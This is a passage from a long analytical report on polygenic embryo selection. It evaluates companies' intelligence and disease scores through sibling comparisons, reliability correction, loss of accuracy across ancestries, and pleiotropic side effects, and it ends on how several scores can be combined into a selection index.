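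Differences in how the teams built their scores probably aren't the main reason. Herasight deliberately left years of schooling out of its training data, which should help, but the twins' intelligence score wasn't trained on schooling either. That score was built from a published GWAS of cognitive tests using versions of LDpred. Herasight built a benchmark score from nearly the same GWAS with similar software, and reports that it also lost little predictive power between UK Biobank siblings. Okbay's team used another score and got 0.82 in a sample that included many of the same people.

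Scaling may explain a smaller part of the gap. The TEDS team appears to have standardized the differences between twins before the regression, which lowers the within-family figure whenever siblings differ more in the trait than in the score. The earlier TEDS analysis did not standardize them, and its results convert to 0.58 for intelligence, so the effect is probably modest.

Who is in the sample may also matter. The TEDS families are representative of their generation in Britain, while UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than average. If struggling families rarely volunteer, families in the sample differ less from one another, and family background contributes less to a score's predictions. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that ordinary GWAS effects for cognitive ability were too small relative to direct effects, rather than too large, and they suggest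 that biased sampling is part of the reason. They also found no drop in the share of variation that common variants explain when they used direct effects (18.8% against 18.6%), whereas Howe's team had found a drop from 24% to 14%. Tan's team thinks that Howe's inclusion of poorly measured variants may have affected the earlier results.

If sampling is the explanation, UK Biobank's ratio is high partly because its population effect is low, and 0.88 would be too optimistic for the general public. But parents choosing an embryo depend on the within-family effect, not the ratio. Herasight argues that volunteering makes its estimate of that effect too low, if anything. A sibling with a low polygenic score who still joined the study probably had other advantages, which would narrow the gap between the siblings' test results.

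The ratio is useful for estimating a score's within-family effect when only its population effect is known. If Herasight's score had the same population effect in ordinary families but the twins' ratio of 0.51, the expected gain from choosing among five embryos would be 3.3 IQ points instead of 5.6. The true figure is probably closer to 5.6 than to 3.3, because the company measured its own score directly in thousands of siblings, which is better evidence than a ratio from a different score. An independent test in a representative sample, such as the TEDS twins, would be more convincing.

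The between-family part of a prediction is worthless for choosing among one couple's embryos, but it is useful to a school trying to find children who will need help with reading. A score improves the school's forecast whether it works through the child's own DNA or as a marker of the home. For that use, the TEDS researchers are right to object to calling the between-family part "bias."

### Correcting for a noisy test

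The figure of 5.6 points depends on Herasight's correction for the noise in the UK Biobank test. The company divided the within-family effect by the square root of the test's reliability:

$$\frac{0.355}{\sqrt{0.607}} = 0.456$$

Random error spreads test results out, so the same difference in ability is a smaller fraction of the spread in results. Suppose that true ability has a standard deviation of 15 points. On a test with a reliability of 0.607, the results have a standard deviation of about 19.3. If a sibling whose polygenic score is one standard deviation higher has 6.8 points more ability, that difference is 0.456 standard deviations of ability but only 0.355 standard deviations of test results.

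The correction is appropriate for estimating how much a child's ability will differ. It would be wrong to use the corrected figure to forecast a result on a similarly short test. It would also be wrong to compare it with another company's uncorrected figure, because that makes the corrected score look better than it is.

The correction also assumes that the errors are unrelated to people's genes and that the reliability is about right. The second assumption is easy to check. Herasight took its reliability of 0.607 from a published study, while data from the nearly 30,000 UK Biobank participants who took the test twice, years apart, give 0.647. Using that figure would lower the corrected effect only from 0.456 to 0.441.

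A more serious problem is that a test can be reliable without measuring intelligence. Stable differences in skill at mental arithmetic, for example, also raise the retest correlation. The corrected figure is therefore the effect on whatever the test consistently measures, which may not be general ability.

Herasight addressed this by combining eight cognitive tests from 36,126 people in UK Biobank and estimating the ability common to all of them. The within-family effect on that common ability was 0.439, and the same kind of analysis in the American children gave 0.435. Both are close to 0.456, so the correction seems sound here. Herasight also ran simulations in which the correction recovered the true effect, but it built them to satisfy the correction's assumptions, so they only confirm the arithmetic.

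The correction raises Herasight's population effect from 0.406 to 0.521 and its within-family effect by the same proportion. The ratio between them stays at 0.88, so the correction doesn't affect the dispute with the TEDS researchers.

### How far to trust sibling comparisons

The main argument for sibling studies is that chance decides which of a parent's genetic variants each child inherits, regardless of the family's income, ancestry or home town, so each family is a natural experiment. If siblings who inherit more height-raising variants consistently turn out taller, something in that DNA must be a cause. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (2026), which reports on Norwegian parents and children, notes that estimates of direct effects from such families tend to be robust to assortative mating and population structure. Estimates of parents' indirect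 effects are less robust.

Embryos from the same parents differ genetically for the same reason siblings do, because each inherits a random mix of the parents' genes. A sibling study is therefore about the closest test of embryo scoring that anyone can run without waiting for the children to grow up.

Fletcher and colleagues argue that researchers have expected too much of sibling comparisons. They simulated a trait affected by 10,000 variants, using DNA from 1,813 families with two parents and two children. Each variant had a direct effect on the child who carried it and an indirect effect through the parents. An ordinary GWAS estimates the sum of these effects and uses it as the variant's weight. Comparing siblings removes the influence of their shared home from the difference in their outcomes, but the weights still include the indirect effects.

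A variant might affect schooling only because mothers who carry it read more to their children. An embryo that inherits the variant would get a higher score than one that doesn't, but their mother would read as much to either child, so that part of the score is noise when ranking the embryos.

In the simulation, a score built from direct effects alone would have a slope of 1 between siblings. With ordinary GWAS weights, the slope is

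$$\frac{\sigma_d^2 + \rho\,\sigma_d\sigma_i}{\sigma_d^2 + \sigma_i^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_d\sigma_i}$$

where $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_i$ are the typical sizes of the direct and indirect effects and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If the two are uncorrelated and the indirect effects have half the variance of the direct ones, the slope is 0.67. If their variances are equal, it is 0.5. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that sibling comparisons using ordinary scores rarely recover the true direct genetic effect.

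This is a strong objection to using sibling studies to work out how much a child's own genes matter for schooling, but a much weaker one to using them to judge a commercial score. A parent wants to know how well that particular score, with its flawed weights, predicts differences between siblings. The embryos' scores contain the same noise as the adult siblings' scores did, so the within-family effect already reflects the predictive power lost to that noise.

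The criticism does matter for companies that report the share of variation explained among siblings. That share depends on how similar the siblings' environments are, as well as on the score. In the simulations, it ranged from less than half to about twice the true direct contribution among strangers, so the slope is the safer figure to ask for.

Another limit of sibling comparisons does matter to parents choosing embryos. Siblings affect each other, and comparing them doesn't remove those effects. A child who does well at school may help his brother with homework, which narrows the gap between them, or the brother may decide to focus on sport instead, which widens it. Howe's team considers such effects modest compared with those of parents, but an embryo chosen today may grow up as an only child and experience none of them.

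A variant's effect may also vary between families. In a family study, only parents with two different versions of the variant provide information about its effect. Veller, Przeworski and Coop (2024), in *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects*, warn that such a study may therefore estimate the average effect for those families rather than for all families. They expect the resulting biases to be smaller than those in ordinary GWAS.

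Random inheritance also doesn't show how a variant works. If teachers give more attention to children who sit still, a variant that makes a child calmer could improve the child's grades through the teachers. A sibling study would correctly count this as an effect of the child's own DNA, but the effect would depend on how teachers behave.

Since much of the loss comes from contaminated weights, one remedy is to estimate the weights within families too. Tan and colleagues did so, and their scores predicted nearly as well between siblings as between strangers. But these scores were less accurate than ordinary ones, because families provide less information per person. For education, the direct-effect score explained 1.8% of the variation among strangers, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary score from the same data.

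The family-based score and the ordinary score might be about equally good for choosing an embryo. The family-based score explains 1.8% of the variance, which corresponds to an effect of 0.13, and nearly all of that should remain between siblings. The ordinary score has an effect of 0.23 between strangers, but an attenuation ratio of 0.56 would reduce it to 0.13 between siblings. Okbay's score, trained on about three million people, would still have a within-family effect of about 0.20, so for now the larger samples of ordinary GWAS more than make up for their contamination. Guan, Tan and colleagues (2025) have since developed a method that estimates direct effects more precisely by adding people without genotyped relatives to the family data, which should narrow the difference.

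## Do scores hold for other ancestries, social groups and generations?

Nearly all of the sibling comparisons used people of European descent, and so did most of the GWAS that supplied the weights. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of GWAS participants with other ancestries at less than 14%. The same score will probably predict less accurately for a couple whose ancestors came from Nigeria or Korea. Accuracy may also fall for a couple who live very differently from the volunteers in the training data, and for any child chosen as an embryo today, who will grow up decades later than those volunteers did.

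### Why weights fail in another population

Most variants in a score are only markers for causal variants nearby, and the linkage disequilibrium that connects the two differs between populations.

Suppose a causal variant, T, adds 0.5 millimeters of height per copy in every population, and a GWAS tests only its neighbor, G. In each of two populations, 40 of every 100 chromosomes carry T and 40 carry G, but the populations differ in how often the same chromosome carries both.

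| Chromosome carries | Training population | Other population |
|---|---|---|
| G and T | 38 | 16 |
| G only | 2 | 24 |
| T only | 2 | 24 |
| Neither | 58 | 36 |

In the training population, 95% of the chromosomes with G also carry T, compared with 3% of those without G. The GWAS therefore gives G a weight of about 0.46 millimeters. In the other population, 40% of chromosomes carry T whether or not they carry G, so G predicts nothing there and its weight only adds noise to the score.

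Some mothers have one copy of G and one copy of T. In the training population, the two are almost always on the same chromosome, so an embryo that inherits G also gets the extra height. In the other population, half of these mothers have them on opposite chromosomes, so an embryo that inherits G from them does not inherit T.

These differences build up because chromosomes exchange segments in every generation, gradually separating variants that used to be inherited together. Markers chosen in Europeans predict especially poorly in African populations, partly because those populations have the most genetic variation and the shortest stretches of linked variants.

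A score's accuracy also depends on how common its variants are in a population. A variant with effect $b$ and frequency $p$ adds $2p(1-p)b^2$ to a trait's variance. If its frequency is 50% in the training population and 5% elsewhere, it explains only about a fifth as much variance elsewhere, even if the score weights it perfectly.

A variant that is rare in the training data gets an inaccurate weight or none, however important it is in other people. *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (Ding, Hou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. Among patients in Los Angeles, those who were genetically furthest from the British training data tended to have fewer neutrophils but higher scores for neutrophil count. This is partly because the score omits Duffy-null, a variant that strongly affects neutrophil counts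 in people of African ancestry but was too rare in the training data to be included.

Differences in environment can also change a variant's effect. A variant that makes people more likely to smoke will cause little lung damage in a place where hardly anyone smokes.

### Accuracy falls with genetic distance

As Alemu and colleagues recount, Martin and colleagues tested European-trained scores for 17 mostly biological traits in 2019 and found them less accurate in people of other ancestries. The share of variation explained was 37% lower in South Asians than in Europeans, 50% lower in East Asians and 78% lower in people of African ancestry. Privé and colleagues extended the work to 245 traits in 2022 and found that accuracy also varies within continents.

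Privé's team trained a score for IQ on British people. According to The Infinitesimal, it explained 2.6% of the variation among British people, 0.6% among Poles, 0.5% among Chinese people and 0.6% among Nigerians. Poles are genetically close to the British, so linkage disequilibrium can't explain why the score predicted no better for them than for Nigerians. The blog's explanation is family background and population stratification, which could make a score predictive in one country but not in another. But the team built and tested its scores within UK Biobank, so many of the Polish participants presumably took a verbal test in their second language, which alone could have weakened the prediction.

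Ding and colleagues replaced ancestry groups with a continuous measure of genetic distance. They summarized each person's DNA in 20 numbers and calculated how far that person was from the center of the training data, 371,018 white British volunteers. Among 36,778 Los Angeles patients, this distance had an average correlation of −0.95 with the scores' estimated accuracy across 84 traits. Even among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. Scores were about as accurate for the closest tenth of Hispanic patients as for the most distant tenth of Europeans.

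That correlation is less decisive than it sounds because the team estimated each person's accuracy from a model in which every variant has the same effect in everyone. Those estimates depend heavily on genetic distance by construction and ignore the environment. *Three Open Questions in Polygenic Score Portability* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared scores with people's actual traits instead. Accuracy was extremely noisy from person to person, and genetic distance explained little of the variation. Measures of socioeconomic status explained about as much as genetic distance.

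The two findings are compatible, because averaging over many people removes most of the noise. When Ding's team grouped patients by distance and checked the score against their measured heights, accuracy fell steadily as distance increased. Distance is therefore a reasonable guide to how well a score works for a population, but a much weaker one for a particular couple.

The decline also depends on the trait and on how accuracy is measured. For several immune traits, Wang's team found that accuracy dropped almost to zero at intermediate distances. For type 2 diabetes, the share of flagged people who had the disease stayed roughly constant as distance increased, while the share of people with the disease whom the score flagged rose.

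Most of these studies report the share of variation explained, which exaggerates the loss to parents. The gain from choosing an embryo is proportional to the square root of that share, so a score that loses 78% of its explained variation still gives 47% of the original gain. Orchid's customer page, *Genetic risk scores are most accurate*, reports average losses in correlation instead. These losses look smaller, but correlation is the more useful scale for a buyer when the trait is one such as height.

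### How much an intelligence score loses

Polygenic scores are less accurate in people of non-European ancestry, and scores for cognition and education lose the most accuracy. Alemu and colleagues tested scores with about 2.9 million variants, based on the largest GWAS available for most traits. In UK Biobank, the average score explained 54% as much variation in South Asians as in Europeans, 31% as much in East Asians and 28% as much in people of African ancestry. For cognition and education, the figures were 43%, 15% and 12%, respectively.

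Herasight's intelligence score appears to do better. The company tested it on the American children in the ABCD study and compared its effect in each group with its effect in European Americans. The last column of the table multiplies 5.6 IQ points, the gain that Herasight's corrected within-family effect implies for choosing among five embryos, by the share of the effect kept in each group.

| Ancestry | Children | Share of effect kept | Approximate 95% interval | Expected gain, five embryos |
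|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | Reference group | 100% | | 5.6 points |
| Hispanic | 1,985 | 89% | 76% to 102% | 5.0 points |
| South Asian | 42 | 88% | 8% to 168% | 4.9 points |
| African American | 1,491 | 66% | 52% to 80% | 3.7 points |
| East Asian | 136 | 59% | 13% to 105% | 3.3 points |

An African American couple would thus lose about two points of expected gain. The Asian figures are close to useless because they come from only 42 South Asian and 136 East Asian children. Given the South Asian result, the score might barely work in that group or might work much better than it does in Europeans.

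Keeping 66% of the effect means keeping 44% of the explained variation, far more than the 12% that Alemu's team found for people of African ancestry. At 12%, the expected gain would be 1.9 points instead of 3.7. The difference is likely due in part to the European ancestry of most African Americans, since the European weights apply better to that part of their DNA. Herasight's use of biological annotations may also have helped by shifting weight toward causal variants, whose predictive value doesn't depend on linkage.

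All these figures come from comparisons of unrelated children. Herasight's sibling tests included only people of European ancestry, so the table relies on the assumption that the score loses no more accuracy between siblings in other groups than in Europeans.

### How much disease scores lose

Herasight has published more on ancestry than its competitors. *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* reports that its 17 disease scores lose accuracy with genetic distance but retain more of it than earlier scores, especially in African and East Asian populations. Herasight measured the decline across eight ancestry groups and acknowledges that gaps remain, particularly for African populations.

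If every group started from the 50% risk in Herasight's example of two affected parents, the relative reductions in type 2 diabetes risk would range from 24% to 40% across ancestries, though the company's paper calls them similar. The starting risks presumably differ as well.

Orchid withheld results it considered too weak. It reported on a disease only if people above the 97th percentile of the score had at least twice the odds of getting it. As of July 2022, customers of European descent received reports on all 12 of Orchid's diseases, while those of South Asian descent received ten, those of East Asian descent nine and those of African descent two. Orchid was thus open about which scores work for which ancestries, but its rule relies on a test of high-risk adults, and parents need to know how well a score ranks siblings.

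Nucleus's evidence is harder to use. *Within- and Between-Family Validation of Nine Polygenic Risk Scores* reports that the scores "maintained significant statistical power in non-European groups" in All of Us, a large and diverse American research program. But a score can lose most of its accuracy and still reach statistical significance if the sample is big enough.

A less accurate score can still be useful. Suppose a type 2 diabetes score explains 21% of liability in Europeans, as Herasight's does, and keeps only 28% of that accuracy in people of African ancestry, the average in Alemu's study. It then explains about 6%. For couples whose child would otherwise have a 20% risk, choosing the lowest-scoring of five embryos lowers the risk to 10.5% with the full score and to 14.7% with the weaker one. The reduction in risk shrinks from 9.5 percentage points to 5.3, which is a loss of less than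 half, even though the score is 72% less accurate.

### What more diverse training data can recover

Data from a second population can show which variants are causal. In the example of G and T, a GWAS in the training population alone can barely distinguish them, even if it tests both. In the other population, T still predicts height and G doesn't, so an analyst who combines the two studies can move the weight from G to T. The improved score should work in both populations and in others that neither study included.

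Researchers are now assembling such data for some diseases. *Multi-ancestry polygenic risk scores for the prediction of type 2 diabetes* (2025) pooled data from 360,000 people with diabetes and 1.8 million without it, 41% of them of non-European ancestry. *Scientists Build a Genetic Score for Alzheimer’s Disease that Works Across Ancestries* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) describes research that used the genomes of 36,362 people in six ancestry groups. That sample is diverse but small, which limits the precision of every weight in the score. Another option is to build scores for a single population, as Chen, Chen and colleagues did in *Population-specific polygenic risk scores for people of Han Chinese ancestry* (2025).

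The choice of method also matters. *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (Momin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods on five traits. PRS-CSx was one of the two best for height and body mass index. It fits weights for several populations together while allowing each its own pattern of linkage.

A label such as "African" is too broad to indicate how accurate a score will be. *Low and differential polygenic score generalizability among African populations*, which used data from South Africa, Uganda and Britain, found that accuracy differs as much between African ancestries as it does between the ancestries of other continents. Adding diverse data improved predictions most for hemoglobin and white blood cell counts, where a few variants common in Africa have large effects. Intelligence and most common diseases depend on thousands of variants with tiny effects, so scores for them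 are unlikely to improve as quickly.

Weights from family studies might help in some cases, because they exclude the influence of stratification and the parental home. Alemu's team also tested scores with these weights. For BMI, an ordinary score kept 5% of its accuracy in people of African ancestry, while the family-based score kept 34%. This suggests that the ordinary score partly reflected influences specific to British society. But BMI was the only one of 24 traits with a clear improvement, and the family-based scores were generally much less accurate to begin with.

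### Couples of mixed ancestry

If one parent is of entirely Norwegian descent and the other of entirely Nigerian descent, all their embryos have the same share of European ancestry, because each gets half of its DNA from each parent. The weights still suit the Norwegian parent's DNA better, so the score will rank the embryos fairly well on the DNA they inherit from that parent and poorly on the DNA they inherit from the Nigerian parent. The expected gain should lie between the gains for the two groups.

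Parents of mixed ancestry, including most African Americans and Latin Americans, pass on more European DNA to some embryos than to others, and average scores differ between ancestries for reasons that may have nothing to do with the trait. Ding and colleagues found that scores rose or fell with genetic distance from the training data for 82 of 84 traits. For 30 of the traits, the trait itself moved in the opposite direction from the score. In UK Biobank, people further from the training data had slightly more schooling but lower scores for it. Capalbo and colleagues warn that ranking such couples' embryos by score may in effect rank them by ancestry.

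This distorts the ranking more when the ancestries' average scores are further apart. Suppose a mother has one European and one African parent. One embryo gets 60% of its maternal DNA from her European parent, and another gets 40%. Since she provides half of each embryo's DNA, their total European ancestry differs by 10 percentage points. If Europeans score one standard deviation higher on average for spurious reasons, this raises the first embryo's score by 0.1 standard deviations relative to the second's. Siblings' scores usually differ by several times that, so most rankings would stay the same. If the spurious gap were three standard deviations, the shift would be 0.3, enough to reverse many close rankings.

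Analysts can correct for the gap. *Admixture-informed polygenic risk reporting using the ePRS framework* proposes calculating the score expected from a person's mix of ancestries and subtracting it from their actual score. Orchid says it also adjusts its scores for ancestry. Capalbo's team considers it unclear whether such adjustments remove all of the scores' dependence on ancestry. The adjustments can't correct weights that are wrong for particular stretches of DNA, and they remove any real genetic differences between ancestries along with the spurious ones.

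### Same ancestry, different lives

A score's accuracy can vary even among people of similar ancestry. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* (Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues, 2020) found that accuracy in UK Biobank depended on people's age, sex and socioeconomic status, although linkage and variant frequencies hardly differed between the groups compared. These characteristics mattered both in the sample used to estimate the weights and in the sample used to test the score.

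Lower accuracy doesn't always mean a smaller gain. Suppose a score one standard deviation higher raises blood pressure by 4 points at any age. If blood pressure has a standard deviation of 12 points among younger adults and 18 among older ones, the score explains 11% of the variation in the younger group and 5% in the older. Choosing an embryo would still change blood pressure by the same amount at both ages. The concern for parents is a change in the effect itself, which they can't infer from a fall in the share of variation explained.

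UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and wealthier than the average Briton, which can also distort the score's weights. If a variant does harm mainly in people who are poor or already ill, a GWAS of these volunteers will underestimate its effect. Testing the score on other UK Biobank volunteers won't reveal the error, because they are unusual in the same way.

Samples recruited differently provide a better check. Alemu's team also used the Health and Retirement Study, which was designed to represent Americans over 50. In that study, scores for people of African ancestry were 23% as accurate as scores for people of European ancestry, compared with 28% in UK Biobank. The overall size of the ancestry gap therefore doesn't seem to be an artifact of who volunteered for UK Biobank.

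### Do genes act differently in different environments?

A gene-environment interaction occurs when a variant's effect depends on a person's circumstances. Large interactions could make a score fail in a new country or generation, even if the analyst knew every causal variant.

One way to look for them is to calculate how much accuracy a score should lose from linkage and frequency differences alone, then see how much of the actual loss is left over. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, attributed 70% to 80% of the loss in African ancestry to those two causes for traits such as BMI and type 2 diabetes. Alemu and colleagues put the average share at 83% for African ancestry, but at only about 33% for East Asian and 25% for South Asian ancestry. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease usually caused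 by smoking, had one of the lowest shares in both Asian groups, about 10%. That fits an environmental explanation but doesn't prove one. The leftover loss could also arise if genes account for less of the variation in those groups, and the Asian samples were too small to settle the question.

The strongest evidence against large interactions comes from people with both African and European ancestry. In their European DNA segments, markers are linked to causal variants much as they are in the training data, so if a European-trained score predicts less well from those segments than in Europeans, the effects themselves must differ. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* made this kind of comparison in UK Biobank and found that effects were nearly the same in people of African and European ancestry for 47 of 53 measured traits, with an estimated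 correlation of 0.98. But everyone in the study lived in Britain, so the result doesn't show whether the effects would be the same for people living elsewhere, such as in Lagos.

Herasight tested whether the effect of its intelligence score varied with parental education, family income or family conflict in more than 5,000 European American children, and found no significant variation. By a rough calculation, the sample was large enough to detect a change of about a tenth in the effect for each standard deviation of income. These three factors are therefore unlikely to change the score's effect much within the range of homes in the study.

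Nobody can test a score in the environment that today's embryos will live in. Most UK Biobank volunteers were born between the late 1930s and about 1970, and a child born in 2027 will turn 40 in 2067. The closest available check is whether a score from the older generation works in a younger one, and Herasight's does so far. Its within-family effect was about the same in the American children as in the British volunteers, although the children were born roughly half a century after the typical volunteer. But the children's figure is imprecise, and they were still far from adulthood.

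Scores for late-life outcomes may transfer less well to later generations. Capalbo's team points out that variants associated with smoking have a major effect on how long today's older adults live. A longevity score trained on that generation would favor embryos with variants that discourage smoking, but those variants would not lengthen the life of a child who was never going to smoke.

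## What else changes when embryos are chosen on one score or on many?

A couple who choose an embryo for its longevity score are partly choosing a child who is less likely to smoke. Other scores have side effects too, good and bad, because the variants in them usually affect more than one trait. Parents who use several scores also need to decide how much weight to give each one.

### How one score moves another trait

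Pleiotropy means that one variant affects several traits. *Heritable polygenic editing*, a 2025 paper about changing many variants in an embryo's DNA, calls it the norm in genetics and notes that some variants protect against one disease but raise the risk of another.

When embryos are selected for one trait, the average shift in another depends on the genetic correlation between the two, which measures how closely variants' effects on the two traits agree across the genome. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and it can be zero even when there is pleiotropy. Suppose that 1,000 variants affect both height and blood pressure. If half of the height-raising versions also raise blood pressure and the other half lower it by as much, the genetic correlation is zero, and an embryo with a high height score is no more likely than its siblings to have high blood pressure later.

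*Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* distinguishes two ways a genetic correlation can arise. The two traits may share some of their biology, or one may cause the other, as would happen if a variant led people to stay in school longer and schooling made them less likely to smoke. In either case, choosing embryos for one trait could also change the other.

A third source of genetic correlation is how people choose partners. If well-educated people tend to marry tall people, their children inherit variants for both traits, and the two look genetically correlated even if no variant affects both. Capalbo and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of mating explains many apparent genetic correlations. Most of the link disappears among one couple's embryos, because each chromosome passes on independently of the others. Choosing an embryo for one trait would then have little effect, good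 or bad, on the other.

The size of a side effect follows from the formula for the gain from choosing the top embryo. The only change is that the within-family effect is now the score's effect on the other trait, $B$:

$$\text{shift in } B = E_n \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}} \times \beta_{w,B}$$

The shift is measured in standard deviations of $B$. Suppose a sibling whose intelligence score is one standard deviation higher averages 0.05 standard deviations higher on some other trait. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos then shifts that trait by 1.539 × 0.707 × 0.05, or about 0.054 standard deviations, which would be less than one point on the IQ scale.

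Even a shift that small can noticeably change the number of cases of a disease, for the same reason that a small shift in the right direction can prevent many. If the other trait is liability to a disease that affects 1% of people, increasing it by 0.054 standard deviations raises the risk to about 1.15%.

### Education, intelligence and psychiatric risk

The best-known example is almost exactly that size. In 2021 Turley and colleagues estimated that choosing embryos by their score for educational attainment would raise the child's risk of bipolar disorder from 1.0% to 1.16%. Their published code, *ESPS sim*, shows that they simulated siblings, so the estimate already accounts for the narrower spread of scores within a family.

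This result amounts to about one extra case of bipolar disorder for every 625 selections, though it sounds more alarming when critics quote it as a 16% increase. The team expected that, in return, a child of European ancestry chosen from ten embryos would get about half a year more schooling. Some parents would accept that trade and others wouldn't, especially if a relative has bipolar disorder, but they can only decide if they know about the link.

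Parents could reduce the risk by also looking at the embryos' scores for bipolar disorder. Turley's team points out that this would only partly work, because the bipolar score is less accurate than the education score. It would also reduce the gain in schooling, since the embryo with the best combination of scores often isn't the one with the highest education score.

People with a higher polygenic score for schizophrenia also tend to have a higher score for years of schooling, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Polygenic scores and PGT-P*. Parents who choose an embryo with a low schizophrenia score might therefore get a child who leaves school slightly earlier.

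Results for schooling don't necessarily apply to intelligence. Among the American children Herasight studied, those with higher intelligence scores had fewer psychotic-like symptoms. The results may differ because schooling also depends on personality, and some variants involved in personality may raise psychiatric risk. Herasight left years of schooling out of its training data, so Turley's example may not apply well to its score. It could apply better to Nucleus's intelligence model, if that model was trained partly on schooling data.

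Geneticists have also reported genetic links between cognitive traits and both autism and anorexia. As a rough rule, if two traits are equally heritable, a score's effect on the second is its effect on the first multiplied by the genetic correlation between them. Herasight's score has a corrected within-family effect on intelligence of 0.456. With a genetic correlation of 0.2, chosen here for illustration, its effect on the other trait would be about 0.09, and choosing the top embryo of ten would raise a 1% risk to about 1.3%. Selecting on a more accurate intelligence score would therefore also cause larger changes in every trait genetically correlated with intelligence.

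The rule probably overstates the risk if the correlation comes from studies of unrelated people. For example, educated parents may be more likely to get a child diagnosed with autism, which would link autism to variants associated with schooling without any shared biology. That part of the correlation would not apply when choosing among siblings.

### The case that side effects are mostly good

Companies reply that diseases tend to go together. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told Soufi, in *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*, that choosing an embryo with a low risk of schizophrenia also tends to lower its risk of severe depression and bipolar disorder. Capalbo and colleagues, who don't share the company's enthusiasm for screening, also find that most pairs of diseases have a genetic correlation that is positive or close to zero. Type 2 diabetes and heart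 attack are positively correlated, as are most pairs of psychiatric disorders. The team found few negative correlations, one of them between schizophrenia and obesity. They consider the risk from pleiotropy minimal, though worth checking in each case.

Genomic Prediction has looked for side effects among the diseases it screens for. Widen and colleagues calculated the correlation between every pair of scores for 20 diseases. Most were slightly positive or near zero, and one of the strongest, between coronary artery disease and high cholesterol, was about 0.22. The clearest exceptions involved diabetes. People with a low score for either type 1 or type 2 diabetes tended to have higher scores for inflammatory bowel disease, and those with a low score for type 1 also tended to have higher scores for depression.

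The company then tested a combined health index in two sibling studies. In the first, Treff and colleagues reported lower rates of all 11 diseases among the selected siblings and no negative pleiotropy. Capalbo and colleagues put the median reduction at 20% and the largest, for heart attack, at 47%. In the second study, which covered 20 diseases, the median reduction was about 8% and the reduction in heart attacks was about 22%. No disease became significantly more common.

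The smaller figures are more believable. If 5% of people have a heart attack, choosing between two siblings would give a 47% reduction only if the index explained about 35% of liability to heart attack. A 22% reduction would require it to explain about 7%.

Herasight looked for side effects of its intelligence score by examining 20 psychological measures in more than 5,600 American children aged nine and ten. Nearly all the clear associations were favorable. A child whose score was one standard deviation higher had, on average, 0.13 standard deviations fewer psychotic-like symptoms, 0.12 fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 0.10 less aggressive and rule-breaking behavior. Higher-scoring children also slept slightly better and were in a good mood more often. They had slightly fewer autistic traits, whereas critics had feared they would have more, but that association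 was not statistically significant after correcting for the testing of 20 measures.

### What the tests could have missed

Genomic Prediction's main result is a weak test for pleiotropy. The index includes a score for each of the 11 or 20 diseases, so choosing by the index selects against all of them directly, and an increase in many of them would be surprising. A better test would be to select on the diabetes score alone and count cases of other diseases, or to select on the index and count cases of diseases it leaves out.

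Widen and colleagues compared the health index of people with and without 11 other diseases, including lung cancer, osteoporosis and bipolar disorder. Most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and in the few clear ones, people without the disease had the better index. The only hint of a downside was that men with a history of alcohol addiction had a slightly better index than other men, but this difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

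This is decent evidence against large side effects on those diseases, but an effect as small as the one in Turley's example would be nearly impossible to detect. If the index had a within-family effect of 0.05 on liability to a disease with a prevalence of 1%, choosing one sibling at random from each of the 21,539 pairs in the later study would give about 215 cases, and choosing by the index would give about 227. That difference of about 12 is smaller than the 15 or so by which such a count typically varies by chance.

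Herasight's psychological scan compared unrelated children, so the associations may partly reflect family background, as the link between BMI scores and exam grades did in the British twin study. Herasight advises reading the scan mainly for the direction of the associations.

The company offers a further argument that the score affects behavior through intelligence and not by some separate path. The score's association with each of the 20 measures was nearly proportional to the association between the children's own test results and that measure. One would expect this pattern if intelligence were the link, but a good home could also produce it by both raising test results and improving behavior.

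The children's age is an even bigger limitation. Bipolar disorder, schizophrenia and anorexia usually begin in adolescence or later, so a study of nine- and ten-year-olds can't show whether the score changes the risk of any of them.

Herasight has better evidence from adult siblings in UK Biobank. Siblings with higher intelligence scores were slightly less neurotic, by 0.049 standard deviations per standard deviation of score. If that held for embryos, choosing the top-scoring embryo of ten would lower neuroticism by about 0.05 standard deviations. This effect is as large as the side effect in the worked example, but it is beneficial. The company also checked 19 diseases in up to 17,661 sets of siblings. Higher scores went with lower estimated risk of all five heart and metabolic diseases, but only the result for hypertension was statistically significant after correction. Estimates for cancers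 and immune diseases were mostly small or imprecise. The company detected no effect on Alzheimer's disease, but only 461 of the siblings had it, and most of the others were still too young.

So large harmful side effects on common physical diseases look unlikely, while a small increase in a rare psychiatric disorder remains quite possible.

A scan is also limited to traits that someone has measured. Large biobanks record blood pressure and grip strength, but rarely kindness or curiosity. *The New Eugenics Companies*, a critical essay by Turkheimer, argues that geneticists borrowed the word "pleiotropy" from cases where they knew what a gene did, and that they have no such knowledge of the genes behind behavioral scores. An association is enough to predict a side effect on a measured trait, but without that knowledge, biology offers little guidance about which unmeasured traits might change.

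### Choosing on several scores at once

Most customers see many scores and have to combine them somehow. The standard tool is a selection index, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

$$I = \sum_k v_k\,\beta_k\,S_k$$

Here $S_k$ is the embryo's score for trait $k$ (higher is better), $\beta_k$ is the score's within-family effect on that trait, and $v_k$ is how much the chooser values a one-standard-deviation improvement in it. If the scores are uncorrelated, the embryo with the highest $I$ has the best expected outcome by the chooser's own standards. Researchers can estimate $\beta_k$ from siblings, but $v_k$ is a value judgment that data can't determine.

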